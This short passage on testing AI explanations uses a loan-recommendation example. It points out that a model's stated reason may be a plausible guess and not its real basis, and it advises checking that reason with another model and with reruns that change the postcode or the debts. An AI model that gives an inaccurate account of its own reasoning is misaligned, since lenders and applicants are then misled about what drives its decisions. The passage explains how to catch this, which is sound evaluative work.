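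It also helps to show another model the same application and recommendation and ask it for the reason. If it gives the same explanation, the first model's report may be no more than a plausible guess, like the students' reports about the novel. The guess could still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the reruns. If changing the postcode alters the recommendation and lowering the debts doesn't, the lender should trust those results over the model's explanation.
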